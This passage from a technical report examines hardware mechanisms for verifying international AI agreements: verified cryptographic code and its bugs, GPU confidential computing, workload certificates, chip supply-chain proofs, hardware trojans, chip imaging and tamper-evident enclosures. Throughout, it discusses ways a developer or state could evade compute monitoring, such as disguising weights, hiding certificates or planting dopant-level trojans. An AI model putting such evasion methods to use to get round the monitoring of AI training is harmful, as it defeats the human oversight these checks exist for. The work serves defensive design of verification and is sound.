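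| Wrong rounding constant for ML-KEM | Specification | Shipped code was correct |
| Missing conversion step for ML-KEM | Specification | Shipped code was correct |
| A 12-bit value declared to fit in one bit | Proof | False statement accepted unchecked |
| Wrong rule for multiplication in ML-DSA | Specification | Proofs relying on it are unsound |

The faults in unverified code are the more immediate danger. The faulty message counter in hpke-rs had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. A chat program would take a long time to send that many, but an interlock that sent NVLink's 900 gigabytes a second in one-megabyte blocks would do so in about 80 minutes.

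The rounding error is a good example of the other kind. ML-KEM expands a small number $x$ of $d$ bits by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by $2^d$ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing, so the formula should be

$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329x+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor.$$

The specification instead added 1664, the right constant for the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. With $x=0$ and $d=1$, the specification gave 832, while the program that users ran gave the correct answer, 0. A completed proof attempt would have exposed the disagreement, but the project's build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it.

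Bhargavan had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) offered the two ML-KEM specification errors and the false one-bit statement as counterexamples. These are serious evidence against the claim that the proofs were complete, since the project's status page listed the relevant modules as fully verified, but they don't show that verified code gave a user a wrong answer.

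The two sides also contradict each other about how changes are verified, which anyone with the files can check. Bhargavan writes that every proposed change must pass verification again before the project accepts it. According to Symbolic Software, the automatic runs never switch on the setting that makes the tool check its slower modules. Symbolic Software is hardly neutral, since it promoted its own competing encryption library in May 2026, but some of the faults have outside confirmation. Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) reproduces a public vulnerability record from August that lists a duplicated step in key generation and a crash where the library should have returned an error.

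Code that connects a verified library to other software can fail too. In March, Symbolic Software reported that Cryspen's connector for a web-security library rejected about 75 per cent of valid signatures of one common type. Such a signature contains two numbers, and the connector required each to be exactly 32 bytes long. The standard encoding adds a byte to roughly half of such numbers, so only about a quarter of valid signatures met the requirement. A guarantee processor with this fault would still reject updates with forged signatures of that type, but it would also reject most genuine ones.

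Those were presumably honest mistakes. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) considers deliberate ones, which matter more between rivals. Cryspen's proofs concern a model that a tool called hax extracts from the program's source code. Symbolic Software describes programs that compile normally, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning, but differ from the extracted model in a way that breaks their security. Proofs about the model would then not reliably apply to the program. A state could deliberately write its firmware this way.

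An inspecting party that reruns a proof therefore has to make sure that its tool checks every module, examine every statement the proof assumes, and get evidence that the model matches the program that will run. At the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, the developers acknowledged that their check for timing leaks applies to source code and doesn't prevent leaks that the compiler introduces. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ in how well they document their limits and rerun their proofs. Those differences seem a reasonable basis for choosing a library. The evidence doesn't support avoiding verified libraries, since most of the dangerous faults were in parts that no proof covered.

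### Confidential computing across many GPUs

Chip makers sell TEEs for data centres under the name confidential computing. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with this feature. A protected virtual machine on the server's main processor checks the GPU's attestation report, then exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. For servers with eight H100s, Nvidia later introduced a mode that encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt NVLink traffic. In January 2026, Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across its processors, GPUs and NVLink connections.

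A product that attests to a whole rack doesn't by itself attest to a frontier training run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 chips, which would fill 228 racks of 72 or 2,048 servers of eight. Software would also have to make these machines check one another's reports, protect the traffic between them and combine the results into one statement about the run.

Confidential computing encrypts a cloud customer's workload to protect it from the machine's operator. Under a treaty, the owner of the machine may also own the workload, and the same encryption would hide a violation from inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that encryption also prevents devices that record traffic between chips from interpreting it. For this monitoring to work, the owner would have to disclose keys to analysis chips under its own supervision, or leave confidential computing off in normal operation.

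Confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. They also say leading AI chips lack a separate module used only for security. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the silicon remain until the chip is replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

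### Certificates for whole workloads

Baker and colleagues propose a further step, in which the chips sign workload certificates that describe what they did. A certificate might state that a cluster produced a model from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a given text. Open-source software for a limited version has existed since 2023. The full version would work roughly as follows:

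1. The developer declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. System software, kept in place by secure boot, compares the declaration with the code and with what happens while the job runs.
3. The software checks whatever the rules require, such as the result of a safety test, or records enough for the inspecting party to check it later in a protected environment.
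4. The chips sign the result and keep a record that the certificate exists.

The second step is the hardest, and it lets a certificate show more than that certain code was loaded. A developer could encode forbidden weights to look like harmless output, or label one block of data as the model while training another. The software can look for typical patterns. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the finished weights are the cluster's main output. Baker and colleagues consider identifying deliberately disguised weights and data an open problem. As with workload classifiers, proving the software correct would not solve it.

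The software is also large. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues suggest using a specialised operating system and a small hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines separate. They estimate that the smaller open-source hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines, several times as many as the seL4 kernel, which was laborious to prove correct. They think formal verification may be possible, but would like more reliable automatic provers first.

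A developer might also hide a certificate that revealed a violation. To prevent this, each chip can keep a signed count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 43 and the developer hands over 42, one is missing. The inspecting party can also add up the computing time on all the certificates. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours, so certificates covering 500,000 leave 220,000 unaccounted for. The developer may say that the chips were idle, and power readings would help check that claim. The time or operation counts on the certificates must also be reliable. Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the weakest basis for metering a developer who might cheat, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

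Chips without the required software could join a cluster and do unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues propose that each compliant chip require a certificate from the others, or that the main processor list every chip it used. They also propose encrypting the connections so that nobody could substitute a different chip later. Within a declared cluster, these measures would provide partial evidence that no other chip did unrecorded work.

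Signed reports from declared data centres can't reveal a hidden one, which sends no reports. Chips that stopped working without regular confirmation from the inspecting party would make a hidden data centre less useful, but only if its owner had no older chips without this lock and no factory making new chips without it. Baker and colleagues therefore rely on other evidence, such as tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

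## From proved source code to a manufactured chip

An attestation report can identify the firmware a chip loaded, but most proofs about firmware concern its source code, which a chip can't run directly. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, a processor runs the machine code, and a factory builds the processor from a set of drawings. The proof applies to the chip in a data centre only if each of these steps preserves what the engineers proved.

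*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) traces the forms a circuit design takes and who handles each one. Engineers write the register-transfer level (RTL) description, the circuit's source code. A synthesis tool turns it into a gate list, which names every logic gate and its connections. Other tools give each gate a position and draw the wires. The layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry produces masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. Some designers leave everything after the RTL to an outside design house, and most can't afford their own foundry.

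Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation commissioned the study, which assumes that the design's owner is trustworthy. Rival states can't assume this, because the owner may be a company that answers to the other government.

| Step | Best evidence that it went right | How an insider could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to machine code | Proof of the compiler or of this one translation; reproducible builds | Doctored compiler |
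| Instruction set to RTL | Proof that the circuit executes every instruction correctly | Altered RTL; back door in a bought-in block |
| RTL to gate list | Equivalence check | Doctored synthesis tool; misuse of test circuits |
| Gate list to layout | Equivalence check on a circuit extracted from the drawing | Blocks that arrive as finished layout |
| Layout to masks | Comparison by the foundry's own tools | Changes hidden among legitimate corrections |
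| Masks to chip | Electrical tests; images of sampled chips | Altered materials; substituted chips |

### Compilers and reproducible builds

A compiler bug can undo a proof about source code. One solution is to prove the compiler itself. For every source program $S$, the theorem states in essence that the machine code can behave only in ways that $S$ allows:

$$\text{beh}(\text{compile}(S))\subseteq\text{beh}(S).$$

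CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a machine-checked proof of this kind. The theorem covers what a program computes but not how long it takes, so a proved compiler can still introduce a timing leak. Engineers can also prove that a single translation is correct, as the seL4 team later did for its kernel.

The inspecting party still has to know that the binary on the chip came from the source code whose proof it checked. A reproducible build produces the same file, bit for bit, for anyone who runs it. Compilers often put the date or a folder name into their output, so engineers first have to remove these sources of variation. Each government can then compile the agreed source on its own computers and compare the file's fingerprint with the one in the chip's attestation report, without having to accept a reference fingerprint from the chip's designer.

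Matching fingerprints don't prove that the compiler can be trusted. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door to the login program and copies the code that does this into every new version of itself. The back door then doesn't appear in any source code. Two governments that use such a compiler would get identical binaries, both containing the back door.

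David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can expose tampering in a compiler by using a second, unrelated one. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles that source again. If neither compiler has been tampered with, the final file is identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. Each government could choose the second compiler for its own test.

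### A processor proved against its instruction set

An instruction set lists the commands a processor executes and the exact effect of each. A compiler proof assumes that the processor carries out these commands as specified, and a processor proof can establish that it does.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) did this for a small open-source processor that Microsoft designed for embedded devices. The processor extends Ibex, the core in OpenTitan, with a form of memory protection called CHERI. On an ordinary processor, a memory address is just a number, which a program can change to any other number. CHERI replaces addresses with capabilities, which also record the range of memory a program may use and what it may do there. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. If the code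 that unpacks updates on a guarantee processor had a capability only for one small buffer, a bug in that code could not reach the secret keys.

The specification was written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. RISC-V International, the standards body, chose a Sail model as its official executable reference in 2020, so two governments would have a public text to start from. Ploix and colleagues built a translator from Sail to the processor's hardware language so that one tool could compare the specification with the processor design. As each instruction reaches the processor's last stage, the tool computes the result the specification requires and checks every register change and memory request against it.

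Checking instructions one at a time could miss a fault that changes a register between them. The researchers therefore also proved that each instruction starts in the state the previous one left behind, and that the processor always reaches another comparison. Let $a_n$ be the specification's state after $n$ instructions, $i_n$ the next instruction with its inputs, and $s_n$ the processor's internal state at the matching moment. If $\text{abs}$ translates internal states into the specification's terms, the result is

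$$a_{n+1}=\text{Spec}(a_n,i_n)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{abs}(s_n)=a_n\ \text{ for all } n\ge 0,$$

apart from cases where the processor is stricter than the specification. It follows that the processor sends the same sequence of requests to memory as the specification prescribes, however long it runs.

The work exposed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the new capability features. The researchers counted four that let a program widen a capability. One was an overflow in the bounds check. To read $w$ bytes at address $a$ from a region that ends at $t$, a program needs $a+w\le t$, but the circuit compared $a$ with $t-w$. With $t=0$ and $w=4$, the 32-bit subtraction wraps around to $2^{32}-4$, so almost every address passed.

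In another bug, the processor marked a malformed load instruction as illegal but still sent its request to memory. If the reply arrived just as another instruction was finishing, the processor merged the two addresses, which could move a capability's bounds. Ordinary tests could easily miss this coincidence. The design was still immature, though, and the researchers expect that intensive simulation would have caught some of the other bugs. The same method also found two bugs in the original Ibex, which is more telling because that processor was ready for production and had been extensively tested. One of these bugs delayed a change in memory protection until after the next instruction.

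The proof has gaps that matter for a compliance device. It leaves out multiplication and division, debug mode and the performance counters. It covers one configuration of the processor, checked against a modified copy of the Sail specification. It also assumes that the processor starts in the state the specification prescribes, although secure boot depends on the first instruction. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found a timing leak that can't be detected by proving that the processor gives the right outputs. An attacker could in principle use the leak to learn a little about any word in memory.

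Rerunning the proof is also harder for a rival than checking a Metamath proof with 300 lines of Python. Ploix and colleagues used Jasper, a commercial tool from the American company Cadence, and combined its results into the overall theorem with a written argument. A Chinese ministry would have to trust Cadence's software or redo the work with another tool. The researchers made the proofs run quickly partly in the hope that non-commercial tools could repeat them.

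Petrie and colleagues propose reviews in which experts from the other side read the design documents and source code, and investigate any choice that looks suspicious and lacks a good justification. A processor proof would let those experts spend less time checking whether the circuit executes instructions correctly and more time checking what the proof leaves out, such as debug mode.

### Machine code on proved hardware

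Another Oxford project bypassed the compiler by analysing the binary directly. In the master's thesis *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Rosemeyer (2025) used Jasper to analyse machine code running on the processor's RTL, one clock cycle at a time. The main target was the unsealer, a small part of the operating system that opens sealed capabilities, which programs can pass around but not use. Rosemeyer proved that the unsealer doesn't leak sensitive capabilities. Rosemeyer also found a bug that exposed a pointer to the unsealed object when an error interrupted the code. The thesis has only partial results for the switcher, which changes from one program to another and has the highest privileges in the system.

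At least two projects had already verified software together with the processor it runs on when Rosemeyer wrote that, to the best of her knowledge, hers was the first to verify binary code executing directly on verified hardware. Her claim is therefore wrong if read broadly. *Verified compilation on a verified processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) connects the proved CakeML compiler to Silver, a proved processor. A single theorem links the program to the hardware, and it covers realistic software, including compilers and proof checkers. Lööw and colleagues also ran the programs on a circuit board. *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) presents a machine-checked theorem that covers a network-controlled light switch, from its application code and drivers through the compiler to a RISC-V processor.

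A narrower claim may still hold, because Rosemeyer analysed an existing binary directly on the RTL of a processor that others had built for practical use. Both earlier projects proved a compiler and a processor against a shared instruction set and joined the results, and the Silver processor was a proof of concept. Rosemeyer's approach suits a few hundred bytes of start-up code, where an inspecting party may not want to trust any compiler. For anything larger, proving the compiler looks more promising, because the proof covers every program it translates. In Rosemeyer's experiments, checking time grew roughly in proportion to program length, but the programs were short.

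### From circuit description to masks

The synthesis tool merges, reorders and removes logic to save space and power, so the gate list looks very different from the RTL. An equivalence checker pairs the registers in the two descriptions. For each pair, it uses a solver to search for an input $x$ with $f(x)\ne g(x)$, where $f$ and $g$ are the functions that compute the register's next value in each description. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two functions agree on every input.

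Suppose an insider adds a few gates that open the interlock when a particular 64-bit number arrives. Testing would almost certainly miss them, but the equivalence checker would report a mismatch and could produce the secret number as a counterexample. If the insider had put the same back door in the RTL, the checker would find no mismatch, because both descriptions would contain it.

Sisejkovic and colleagues note that design houses often add wiring and registers that give access to a chip's internal state, so that the factory can test finished chips. Engineers normally run the equivalence check with test mode switched off, because the added circuits would otherwise look like errors. The result therefore doesn't cover test mode, when these circuits could carry secret keys out through a pin. The specification has to require that test mode be permanently disabled before the chip generates its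 keys, and someone has to check that it is disabled in finished chips.

A tool can check the layout in the same way, by extracting the circuit from it and comparing that circuit with the gate list. However, suppliers sell some blocks, such as memories, as finished layout for a particular foundry, and the buyer may not have a gate list to compare them with. The foundry then adjusts the shapes on the masks so that they print correctly. Even a mask that nobody has tampered with therefore differs from the layout, and an inspector would need the foundry's confidential process data to distinguish a correction from sabotage.

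These checks are only as reliable as the tools that perform them, and design houses typically use tools from Cadence or Synopsys, both American companies. Checking one company's output with the other's tools helps protect against mistakes or a single dishonest employee, but not against a government that could pressure both companies. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) states that much security checking before manufacture still depends on labour-intensive methods, and that flaws introduced at this stage can remain undetected in deployed chips.

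### Why the proof stops at the factory

Everything up to the masks exists as a file, so two governments can hold identical copies and use software to compare them bit by bit. The finished chip is a physical object, and a proof about its design shows only that the chip meets the specification if it behaves as the gate list describes. Checking whether a given chip does so requires measurement.

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, the extended version of a 2013 paper) showed that one can be made without adding gates or wires. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The researchers changed the type of dopant in existing transistors, which fixed some signals at a constant value. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable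 Hardware Trojans* quotes them as saying the modified circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers", so it resists optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

One target was the random number generator design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator still produced 128-bit numbers, but they depended on far fewer unpredictable bits, and the attacker could choose how many. With 32 such bits, the numbers still passed standard statistical tests, but an attacker who knew the alteration had only about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. The same alteration in a guarantee processor would undermine its secret keys and random rechecks without invalidating the proofs about its code and circuits.

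In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara and colleagues found that an electron microscope can detect these supposedly undetectable changes. It can distinguish the dopant types after a laboratory has stripped the chip down to the layer just above the transistors. They estimated that this takes up to 16 times as many images as imaging a layer of wiring. An inspector who looks only at the wiring would still miss a change in the dopants.

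Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in the wild. This is weak evidence of safety, because trojans are designed to avoid detection. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* concludes from known betrayals by suppliers, including a deadly one, that undetected malicious hardware is likely in use today.

### Comparing finished chips with their designs

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best public test of chip inspection, by Endres Puschner and colleagues. They examined chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). Since they couldn't alter finished chips, some of the team made small changes to the design files so that the files no longer matched the chips. Other members then photographed the lowest layers of the chips with an electron microscope and searched for differences without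 knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those on the three older chip generations. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of standard cells, the small blocks that perform logical operations. The software also raised about 500 false alarms across more than 1.5 million cells, roughly one per 3,000 cells.

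At that rate, a small processor with 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, which a few specialists could check by hand. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Even if only a tenth of them were in standard cells of ten transistors each, the same rate would produce more than 260,000 false alarms. The H100's much finer features would probably also make the images harder to read.

These results favour a separate guarantee processor made with older technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an auxiliary processor needs much less performance than the AI chip, so 40 or 65 nanometres may be enough for its control core. The interlock's encryption circuits are harder to make with older technology because they have to keep up with the accelerator's traffic. Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die, which Petrie and Aarne consider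 hardest to evade, would make it much harder to inspect.

The Bochum test is limited evidence about a state attacker. The researchers chose the changes themselves, and they photographed only the lowest layers, so detecting a change confined to the wiring above would require more images. The test also did not establish that the method could detect altered dopants.

### Random samples

Preparing a chip for this kind of imaging destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. As with rechecked operations, a random sample of $n$ chips contains at least one altered chip with probability $1-(1-f)^n$, where $f$ is the altered fraction. The inspectors must also recognise the alteration when they see it. If all the altered chips carry the same one, a method that misses it once will probably miss it every time. With $d$ as the chance that the method can see this kind of alteration at all, the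 overall chance of detection is roughly

$$P\approx d\,\bigl[1-(1-f)^n\bigr].$$

Bochum's results suggest $d=37/40$, or 92.5 per cent, for the changes tested there. If 1 per cent of chips are altered, a sample of 300 then gives $P$ of about 88 per cent. If 0.1 per cent are altered, the same sample gives 24 per cent, and reaching 88 per cent takes 3,000 chips. $P$ cannot exceed 92.5 per cent however large the sample, but better microscopes can raise that limit and would be a better investment than thousands of extra samples.

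Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If a million devices were produced, a state that wanted 10,000 altered ones for a secret training run would have to alter 1 per cent of them. If it changed the only set of masks, every chip would carry the alteration and a single sample might reveal it. But sampling works badly when a state needs only a few altered chips, for example in devices that issue keys to all the others.

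The inspectors have to choose at random from chips already delivered, or the factory could supply good ones for testing. They also have to be honest, and nobody can check their work by repeating the examination, because it destroys the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* is a set of workshop notes in which cryptography researchers look for a shared quality-assurance procedure that doesn't rely on the manufacturer's honesty alone. A workable version for two governments might have both watch a laboratory prepare each chip and keep their own copies of the raw images. The Bochum team published all its images, design data and software, so others can already check its conclusions.

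### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. The factory doesn't know which part of the chip will check signatures or count operations, so it can't easily alter the chip to target those functions. The parties could also place the circuits differently on each device. Lööw and colleagues ran their proved processor on an FPGA, which shows that a proved design can fit on one.

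The attacker can still target the fixed parts, such as the circuit that loads the configuration and the pins through which all data passes. An alteration that copies the contents of every register to a hidden memory would work wherever the buyer put the guarantee processor. The configuration is a file, often produced with the vendor's proprietary tools. Anyone who can replace it can replace the whole processor, so the parties would need to protect it as carefully as the firmware. FPGAs are also slower and bulkier than purpose-built chips, so they suit the control core better than the interlock.

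### Processors from several makers

The parties could run guarantee processors from different makers in parallel and compare their outputs, so that they don't have to trust one factory. If each side supplies one processor and both must approve a workload, a false approval requires altering both. But either maker could build in a way to withhold approval, which would shut down the other side's data centres. With three processors from different makers and a majority vote, one dishonest maker can neither approve a forbidden workload nor block a permitted one, but two makers working together can do both.

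Formal proof makes this arrangement more useful. Engineers would ordinarily want three different designs so that one design error couldn't affect all three processors. If the makers all use the same proved RTL, the proof rules out many of those errors, and the vote mainly has to guard against sabotage in manufacturing. The circuit that compares the outputs is a new point of attack, but it can be very simple, with features large enough to inspect thoroughly.

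Random numbers need special treatment, because honest processors would produce different ones and never agree. Each processor can first send the others a fingerprint of its number, then reveal the number itself. The device combines them bit by bit with exclusive-or:

$$r=r_A\oplus r_B\oplus r_C.$$

Because each processor commits to its number before seeing the others, $r$ is unpredictable before the reveal if at least one processor is honest. This would defeat Becker's attack on the choice of operations to recheck. It works less well for secret keys, because every processor learns $r$ and a dishonest one could leak it. In general, voting protects the verdict but doesn't stop a dishonest processor from leaking the secrets it sees.

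The arrangement also depends on the makers being independent. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) ranks hardware trojan threats by which parties work together. Three brands may share a foundry, as most makers of advanced AI chips do, and a government can give the same order to every firm on its territory. Older manufacturing technology also helps here, because more countries, including China, have foundries for it.

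### Matching the checks to the chip

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

For flexHEG, the guarantee processor, interlock and tamper circuits would belong in the top tier, with proofs, equivalence checks by both sides, imaging of random samples and perhaps several manufacturers. The accelerator could receive lighter checks because the design already treats it as a black box and monitors its inputs and outputs. Those checks still have to include a search for hidden radios and other connections that bypass the interlock.

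Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral authorities to verify chips, and ways to share factory data while protecting trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues doubted that every major power would trust the same inspector with the contents of a data centre. Inspecting guarantee processors should be easier. If their design is open, the inspectors learn no AI secrets, and each side can send its own specialists instead of a neutral body. The foundry's manufacturing methods would remain sensitive, which is another reason to use an older process. The work still has to start before a crisis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists chip supply chain tracking and mutually trusted computing infrastructure among the measures that need substantial preparation.

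## Tamper evidence and physical attack

Even if a chip matches its design when it leaves the factory, it then spends years in a building its owner controls. The owner can drill into it, attach probes or examine it under a microscope unobserved. The secure enclosure must either leave evidence of this tampering that inspectors can detect or prevent the owner from gaining anything by it.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) distinguishes four functions an enclosure can serve. Tamper evidence leaves marks for an inspector to find later. Tamper resistance makes entry slow and costly, like the walls of a safe. Tamper detection uses sensors to detect an intrusion as it happens, and tamper response reacts to a detected intrusion, for instance by erasing keys.

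### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The simplest enclosure is a locked case with seals that deform permanently if anyone removes them. Seals need no power, and most data centres already have cameras running day and night. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt both the seals and the cameras from nuclear monitoring fairly easily. But a seal raises no alarm, so it works only if someone inspects it and can tell the original from a good copy.

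A conductive mesh is a dense pattern of fine electrodes in an enclosure's walls. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge), and a cut changes the reading. The spacing of the electrodes determines how small a hole the mesh can detect. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh whose electrodes are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, so that a 0.3 mm drill destroys at least two of them. A thinner drill may change the reading less.

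Radio sensing can cover a whole server. Antennas inside a metal case send out radio waves and record the reflections, which change when a foreign object enters. Staat and colleagues tested this by having a robot push metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. In a ten-day test on a running server, where fans and temperature changes disturb the signal, it reliably detected a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm, almost halfway through the 90 mm high server. Parts of a case may have poor radio coverage unless the designer adds antennas.

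An attacker might also manipulate the radio signal, according to Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. They added a surface with adjustable reflections so the device can change its own radio environment, and report that this made detection more secure and more sensitive.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) studies a foil of electrodes wrapped around a circuit board. Each time the device starts, it measures capacitances across the foil and computes its key from them. A large enough hole in the foil changes many of the measurements, so the device computes the wrong key. Because the device stores no key, its owner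 can switch it off completely, whereas a mesh that guards a stored key needs power for the device's whole life.

Petrie and Aarne note that computing the key may take seconds, so a running device also needs sensors that react within milliseconds. They add that the computed key then sits in ordinary registers, where a probe might read it unless the layout forces the attacker to break the PUF first.

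### Erasing keys and disabling chips

Erasing the signing key stops the device from producing valid reports, but the accelerator still works, so the inspecting party has to notice that the reports have stopped. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. Staat and colleagues add that a device with active sensors must treat a loss of power as tampering, because an intruder could have altered the sensors while they were off. Such a device needs a battery, and it will also treat an empty battery as tampering.

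Stopping the accelerator from computing is harder. One idea is to encrypt its firmware with the PUF key, so that the accelerator cannot start if its enclosure is damaged. Petrie and Aarne doubt this would stop a sophisticated adversary, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to revive every chip. A rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

The alternative is to destroy part of the chip. Capacitors charged during normal operation can send a surge through vulnerable circuits. This suits retrofits because it needs only simple additions to the board. Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer can spread thousands or millions of them across a chip that works only while they have the right pattern of open and closed connections, but this requires changing the chip itself. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive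 material on the chip's surface that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

### What a proof can cover

Suppose $x_i(t)$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $t$, $\bar x_i$ is its reference value from when the enclosure was closed, and $\theta$ is the largest deviation the device tolerates. Engineers can prove that the alarm logic satisfies

$$\exists i:\ |x_i(t)-\bar x_i|>\theta\;\Rightarrow\;\text{every copy of the key is gone by }t+\Delta.$$

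To conclude that an intruder never gets the key, they also need

$$\text{intrusion at time }t\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i:\ |x_i(t)-\bar x_i|>\theta,$$

and the intruder must need longer than $\Delta$ to reach the key. These are claims about drills, lasers, X-rays and tools that nobody has invented yet. Tests can support them for the attacks someone has tried, but a proof can only assume them.

The provable part is still easy to get wrong. The prototype by Staat and colleagues averages ten successive measurements to reduce noise. If one of them deviates by $5\theta$ and the rest are normal, the average deviates by only $0.5\theta$, so no alarm sounds. A verification tool would report that this code violates the formula above, and the designers would have to decide how brief a disturbance they can safely ignore. Designers may also let the reference value follow slow changes as the enclosure ages.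 Without a limit on the total adjustment, a large change could build up gradually and never trigger the alarm.

Compilers routinely delete instructions that overwrite data the program never reads again, because doing so doesn't change the program's output. A compiler may therefore delete the instructions that overwrite a key just before shutdown, leaving the key in memory even though the source code erases it. Even a formally verified compiler can do this if its correctness proof covers only the program's output. Engineers can avoid the problem by proving that the machine code erases the key or by building erasure into a circuit. Laboratory tests are still needed to determine whether the memory cells keep a physical trace of the old key.

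The sensor can also be analysed mathematically, given a statistical model of it. Maringer and Hiller treat the attacker as an eavesdropper who destroys some of the foil's measuring cells and reads the rest. They show that 1,400 cells can give 128-bit security, meaning that the attacker faces about $2^{128}$ guesses. This holds if the attack destroys at least 18 per cent of the cells (about 250) when the attacker can read only digitised measurements, or 36 per cent (about 500) when the attacker can read the raw analogue values. The guarantee does not cover a drill thin enough to destroy fewer cells, and only experiments can show how many a given drill destroys.

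Maringer and Hiller also prove a lower limit on the number of cells a secure design needs. In one practical scenario, where each measurement is rounded to one of eight levels, 128-bit security requires at least 459 cells. Such limits are useful between rivals because a government's engineers can reject an inadequate design by calculation, without attacking a sample. They used their limit to show that an existing implementation either leaks information through its stored error-correction data or is insecure in some other way.

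### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and each tray of an NVL72 rack holds four Blackwell chips. Nearly all of that heat has to pass through any enclosure meant to keep intruders out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling as an unsolved problem for these enclosures, along with the fast data connections between chips, which also have to pass through them.

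The boundary can run between the chip and its cooler if it is very thin and conducts heat very well. Otherwise it has to enclose the cooler and let air or liquid through. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, with radio sensors checking the foam's shape. For liquid, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Sensors tested in ordinary servers may not cope with these conditions. The radio tests used an old two-processor machine, and fans and temperature changes were already the main sources of measurement noise.

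Broken hardware also needs replacing, preferably without opening the enclosure. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 466 interruptions on about 16,000 chips, which is equivalent to one about every 26 days for a 72-chip rack. Confirmed hardware issues caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Many such faults clear after a restart, but some require a technician. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, which works better in a rack like the NVL72, where all traffic goes through central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Smaller enclosures avoid much of the problem but must fit each type of accelerator more closely. Radio sensing has an advantage for repairs because a technician can open the case and then record a new reference. Inspectors would have to be present, or the owner could alter the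 device during the repair.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. One response is to send an inspector to look at a seal. If the response is instead to destroy a $30,000 chip, one false alarm per device every ten years would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $300 million a year. Short tests can't rule out much higher rates. Ten days without a false alarm on one server is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 0.3 a day, which would be 30,000 a day across 100,000 devices. PUF designers set demanding targets. Maringer and Hiller mention failure rates below one in a million, or even one in a billion, each time the device computes its key. If all 100,000 devices restarted daily, a rate of one in a million would mean about 37 failures a year.

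### Certified devices and broken seals

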